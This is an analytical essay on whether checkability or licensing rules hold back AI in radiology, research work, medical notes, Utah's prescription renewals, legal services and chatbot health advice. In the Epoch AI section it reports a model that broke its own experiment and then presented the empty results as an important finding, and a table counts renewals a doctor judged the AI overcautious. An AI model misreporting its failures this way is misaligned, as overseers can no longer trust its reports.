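Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, work under the same licensing and malpractice rules as other doctors, but a biopsy or a later scan can often show whether their reading was right. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists and expected computers to replace them within five years, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the remark, distinguishes Hinton's prediction about what AI would be able to do, which was within his expertise,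 from his advice about training, which depended on many other things. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton has since narrowed his forecast to image analysis.

Many AI radiology products did reach the market. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports that 25 were on the US market in 2016. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports 1,041, about three quarters of the AI medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved. The company Qure.ai has products in more than 2,100 US hospitals.

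But the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Fortune. This growth is weak evidence of how well the software works, because an ageing population needs more scans and the supply of new radiologists is limited. The number of scans each radiologist reads is a better measure. Marit Health's *Radiology shortage AI was supposed to prevent*, a company blog post, cites a journal study that found an average of 49.1 examinations a day in early 2018 and 49.4 in early 2024. Hundreds of products had made radiologists almost no faster, at least before the latest models came out.

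Payment and liability are one explanation. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays a doctor to interpret a scan and seldom pays separately for AI. Federal law also requires a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram. A hospital that let software read scans alone would lose the fee and take on more of the liability.

Payment can spread a tool that doesn't help. In the early 2000s Medicare began paying extra for software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and within about ten years most US clinics used it. Constance Lehman and colleagues then compared about 500,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it. Hospitals also adopted Epic's first sepsis model without testing it.

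The other explanation is that the software is less reliable than its test scores suggest. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. It scored an AUC of 93% on new X-rays from the same two systems and 82% on X-rays from a third. The model had partly learned to recognise which system an X-ray came from, which helped because pneumonia was far more common at one than at the other. That model is old, but a hospital buying a newer one still has to check how well it works on its own patients.

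The flat reading rate is hard to blame on payment or liability, because the rules already let radiologists use AI as an assistant. A radiologist who trusted the software could glance at each normal scan, move on and collect the same fee. Most don't seem to work this way, probably because checking the software's "no cancer" result means looking at the whole scan, as they would without the software.

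Alerts also take work to check. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and the software correctly classifies 95% of the sick patients and 95% of the healthy ones. In 1,000 scans, it flags nine or ten of the ten sick patients and about 50 healthy ones, so about five in six alerts are false.

Radiologists who rely on the software are also less accurate when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and only 46% when it was wrong. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees AI at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that she would speak to a colleague who accepted 99 of 100 results from a tool known to be 95% accurate. That colleague would have accepted at least four of the tool's five errors.

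How much reading work the same software can save depends on local rules. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, software sorted the scans and most got only one reader. Reading work fell by 44%, and the clinics found 29% more cancers than with the usual method. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each scan, so cutting a reader would leave none.

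In 2018 the FDA authorised software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. Insurers can pay for the test, and specialists can check its results. Yet Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 claims for it between January 2021 and June 2023 in a large database of US insurance claims. The database misses some patients, but that is still a small number when tens of millions of Americans have diabetes. To offer the test, a clinic has to buy the camera, train someone to use it and refer the patients who test positive.

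A commenter on *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that AI reading of scans may be illegal partly because it doesn't work well enough to be made legal. The eye test supports this, since regulators authorised it after a trial showed that it worked. But most radiology products never had to pass such a trial, because their makers sought approval only for tools that assist a doctor.

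Payment and liability seem to explain why software almost never reads scans alone, while the effort of checking its output better explains why radiologists aren't faster. The main flaw in radiology as a test case is that its readings are harder to check than they look, because only patients with suspicious scans get a biopsy and developers often take their training labels from radiologists' own reports. Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job.

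### Research work at Epoch AI: hard to check, but unrestricted

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether models could do its own work. No law requires a licence to design a chart or plan an experiment, and a client can't sue Epoch for malpractice. If licensing and liability were the main reasons AI lags in expert work, the models should have done well.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee gets. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff then graded the results against the standards they apply to each other.

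*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October 2026 round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the required criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. No model met the employee standard in either round.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style to work from, but it designed a chart too crowded to read easily. A designer can see in seconds that a chart is cluttered, but writing an automatic score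 for clarity that a model could train on is much harder.

The most serious flaw is in how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Had they kept it, AI would have passed at least one task, so the finding that no model passed any is partly a result of removing tasks that models could pass.

The test is also small. Even if the 11 tasks were a random sample of Epoch's work, a model that failed them all might still be able to do up to 24% of that work. The graders might also have been strict, because they were employees judging a possible replacement for themselves.

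Epoch's use of AI for the chart task is at least as informative as the scores. Once the model was good enough, staff began partly automating that step in their daily work, without waiting for a legislature, an insurer or a licensing board. In Utah, by contrast, doctors were still approving every AI renewal seven months after the state waived its licensing rules.

A larger test of mostly unlicensed work gives similar results. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, such as animation, product design and data analysis, and human evaluators compare their work with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index was released. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, and stronger models have come out since. AI is improving quickly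 at this work, but it was still failing most projects, even though most of the work requires no license.

These results suggest that ending licensing would not make AI ready to do most open-ended professional work without supervision. They don't prove that missing ground truth is the reason, because open-ended tasks also tend to be longer and to depend more on background knowledge, and either could explain the failures. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, an earlier version of the test, openly relied on subjective grading, and nobody has found a way to avoid that for this kind of work.

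### AI that writes medical notes: hard to score, but signed by a doctor

Ambient AI scribes record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft a note from it. A visit has no single correct note, but the doctor was in the room and can read and correct the draft fairly quickly. The doctor signs the note, and existing rules need no change.

These tools have spread quickly. The Permanente Medical Group, which provides the doctors for Kaiser Permanente in northern California, reported that 7,260 of its physicians used them in about 2.6 million visits over 63 weeks. It estimated that they saved 15,791 hours of documentation, or only about 22 seconds a visit.

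Two randomised trials published in 2025 give better evidence. At the University of California, Los Angeles, Paul Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors to one of two products or to their usual method. Doctors with one product spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, while the other product showed no clear saving. Doctors used the tools in only about 30% of visits, so the effect per recorded visit was probably larger. Doctors reported that the drafts occasionally contained errors that mattered clinically.

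At the University of Wisconsin, Majid Afshar and colleagues gave 66 clinicians a scribe at different times, in random order. Documentation time fell by about 30 minutes a day, and clinicians reported less exhaustion. The trials used different products and measured time differently, so they can't easily be compared, but both found savings that were useful rather than transformative.

Studies without a control group tend to show better results. In one study of 263 clinicians at six health systems, the share reporting burnout fell from 52% to 39% within 30 days. The clinicians had volunteered for the new tool, and some would probably have felt better after a month without it.

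Doctors adopted AI scribes even though notes have no single right answer and medicine has licensing and liability rules, which is evidence against the simplest version of each explanation. The scribes' success fits the idea that being able to check output during use matters more for adoption than being able to check it during training. The savings are limited partly because the doctor still has to read each note before signing it. A hospital could save more by filing notes unread, but then nobody would catch the errors.

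This case is flawed because notes are easier to check than most legal or medical judgements. A reviewer can catch an invented symptom by comparing the notes with the recording of what the patient said, but the recording can't show whether the doctor asked the right questions.

### Prescription renewals in Utah: the same task under looser rules

Utah has come closest to running an experiment on licensing. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene. Since January 2026, an AI system from the health technology company Doctronic has processed renewals for people whose earlier prescription came from a licensed provider.

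In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic, or against a doctor named as prescriber who relies on the AI, for renewals within the agreement. The system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new one or change a treatment plan. Injured patients can still sue and privacy law still applies, so Utah changed the licensing rules but left most of the law on liability and data alone.

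The company has to earn its independence in three phases. In the first, doctors review every case. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, reports that this phase covers the first 250 patients and that 192 drugs are permitted. The company checks 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cover the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them approved. The table applies these percentages to 100 typical requests.

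| What happened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | about 66 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second approved | about 4 |
| Neither doctor approved the AI's recommendation | about 2 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who agreed that it should | about 19 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought it overcautious | about 9 |

The 97% agreement rate comes from an easier test than the 91% rate, because a recommendation passes if either doctor accepts it. The second doctor agreed with the first one's objection about a third of the time. If objections were random, that rate would be closer to 9%, so some of the first doctors' objections were probably about real problems and not just personal caution.

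The numbers come from the company's own physicians, who judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might never know about it. Utah's AI office has started an independent review. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, which would help solve this problem but bring back the difficulty of obtaining closed records.

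The office's status report after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no serious safety incidents but noted that there was not yet robust evidence of benefit. Doctors were still authorising every renewal, so the absence of reported harm is better evidence about the AI and the doctors together than about the AI alone. A sample of 250 patients would also be too small to establish the AI's safety. Even if doctors found no dangerous recommendations among them, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 in every 100,000 renewals.

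Doctronic and the state's medical board disagree about how checkable a renewal is. In its proposal, Doctronic describes most renewals as routine and says clinicians often approve them without any contact with the patient. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot in April, arguing that each renewal requires reassessment, including checking for side effects, drug interactions and whether the drug still works. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every case. The board members have an interest in keeping the work with doctors, but they may still be right that a renewal involves more than following a protocol.

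Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher whom TechTarget cites, adds that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if its errors injure patients, and that a company could change the tool substantially after approval without the same scrutiny.

Under the simplest institutional explanation, autonomous use should have risen soon after the rules loosened. It has not, although the pilot is less than a year old. Even with the licensing barrier gone, the state wanted proof that the AI was right before letting it work alone, and the only proof available was doctors' agreement. This fits the one-problem view better than either of the simpler explanations.

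Utah is nevertheless widening the exception. In October it added three pilots, covering refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne service starts at $4.99 a month and goes through three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's programme (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). Acne is a cautious choice, since mistakes are usually minor and the patient can see within weeks whether the treatment works.

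### Legal services and therapy under different rules

Utah and Arizona also loosened their rules on legal services. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened a trial scheme that let approved companies offer legal help through software or people who aren't lawyers. Arizona has let non-lawyers own law firms since January 2021. Researchers at Stanford Law School found that the number of such firms in Arizona grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 by April 2025. Utah tightened its scheme, and the number of approved companies there fell from 39 to 11.

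The researchers saw few signs of harm to consumers, but they found that most of the new businesses still relied on lawyers. The reforms did more to attract investors than to automate lawyers' work. Much of the period studied came before capable language models, so this is only weak evidence against the institutional view.

England is a better comparison because its rules have been loose for longer. Anyone there may give ordinary legal advice, and only a few activities, such as conducting a lawsuit or speaking in court, require authorisation. If laws on the unauthorised practice of law were the main obstacle, England should be well ahead of the United States in automated legal advice for the public. England has some of these services but is not obviously ahead.

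In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised its first law firm built around AI, Garfield.Law. The firm helps small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Clients approve each step, and named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces. The regulator considered the risk of invented cases too high, so the system isn't allowed to propose case law.

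The regulator thus made an exception for a task that is unusually easy to check, since an invoice shows how much is owed and when it was due, and excluded the part where AI was known to be unreliable. Utah's choice of renewals fits the same pattern. Both tasks also have fairly low stakes, so caution about harm would explain the choices equally well. Garfield.Law is one small firm, so it can't show what would happen if hundreds followed.

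DoNotPay, a US company that advertised a "robot lawyer", reached customers despite the licensing laws. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The complaint was about unproven quality rather than a missing licence.

Some states have instead restricted AI in therapy. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists there may still use it for administrative work. Nevada passed a similar restriction that year, while Utah required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

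A trial had already suggested that at least one such chatbot could help. In the 2025 study, by researchers at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used a chatbot called Therabot or joined a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by 51% on average among those using it. But a waiting list is a weak comparison, and staff monitored the conversations. A ban applies to chatbots whether or not they have trial evidence, whereas regulators could distinguish between them by basing licences on tested results.

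Comparing Illinois with Utah over the next few years could show whether such bans reduce harm. But the Illinois ban mostly restricts companies that openly offer therapy, so residents can still discuss their depression with a general chatbot that doesn't call itself a therapist.

### People who ask chatbots directly

Licensing rules barely restrict people who use AI for themselves. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. People representing themselves in court also rely heavily on AI, as the growing number of invented citations in their filings shows.

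Doctronic needed no waiver for its free chatbot, which tells people about their symptoms. The chatbot had handled more than 14 million chats by the time of the company's proposal to Utah, and tens of thousands of people used it every day. To renew a patient's existing blood pressure prescription, however, the company needed a contract with the state, monthly reports and a doctor's approval. Checking the chatbot's work is arguably harder than checking a renewal. The rules therefore depend much more on who performs the legal act of prescribing than on how easily someone could spot a mistake.

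This comparison strongly supports the view that institutional barriers hold back autonomous use, because people took up AI advice in very large numbers when they did not have to go through a licensed professional. But price and convenience also differ, since the chatbot is free and available at night, and people may use it for questions they would never have taken to a doctor.

Heavy use doesn't mean that the advice works. In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

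| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | no worse than the model users | no worse than the model users |

The models seemed able to find the answer, but people left out symptoms, misread the replies or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Somebody with medical training would have known which details to mention and which suggestion to doubt. The gap between a model's score and the results people get when they use it is one reason test scores like MAI-DxO's can overstate the benefit to patients.

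The study's participants were imagining an illness, so they may have taken less care than someone in pain. The models were from 2024, and newer ones are better at asking follow-up questions. Repeating the study with those might well show a smaller gap, though users would still have no easy way to tell a good answer from a bad one stated confidently.

### Which cause each case favours

The table gives the better-supported explanation in each case. "Checking" means missing ground truth or the effort of confirming an answer, and "rules" means institutional barriers.

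| Case | Performance | Adoption | Autonomous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | Checking, weakly: accuracy falls at new hospitals | Checking: reviewing a scan takes about as long as reading it | Rules, mainly payment and liability |
| Research at Epoch AI | Checking: weakest on open-ended tasks | Checking: use follows once quality is good enough | Checking: no rules apply |
| AI medical notes | Neither: drafts are usable | Neither: use spread quickly | Both: a doctor must sign, and errors still occur |
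| Utah prescription renewals | No clear lag | Rules: the service needed a waiver | One problem: the state wants proof first |
| Looser rules on legal services | Not measured | Neither: looser rules brought little automation | One problem: exceptions go to easily checked tasks |
| Chatbot advice to the public | Checking: users can't judge or use the answers well | Rules: use is very large where they barely bind | Rules: people act on advice that no professional has reviewed |
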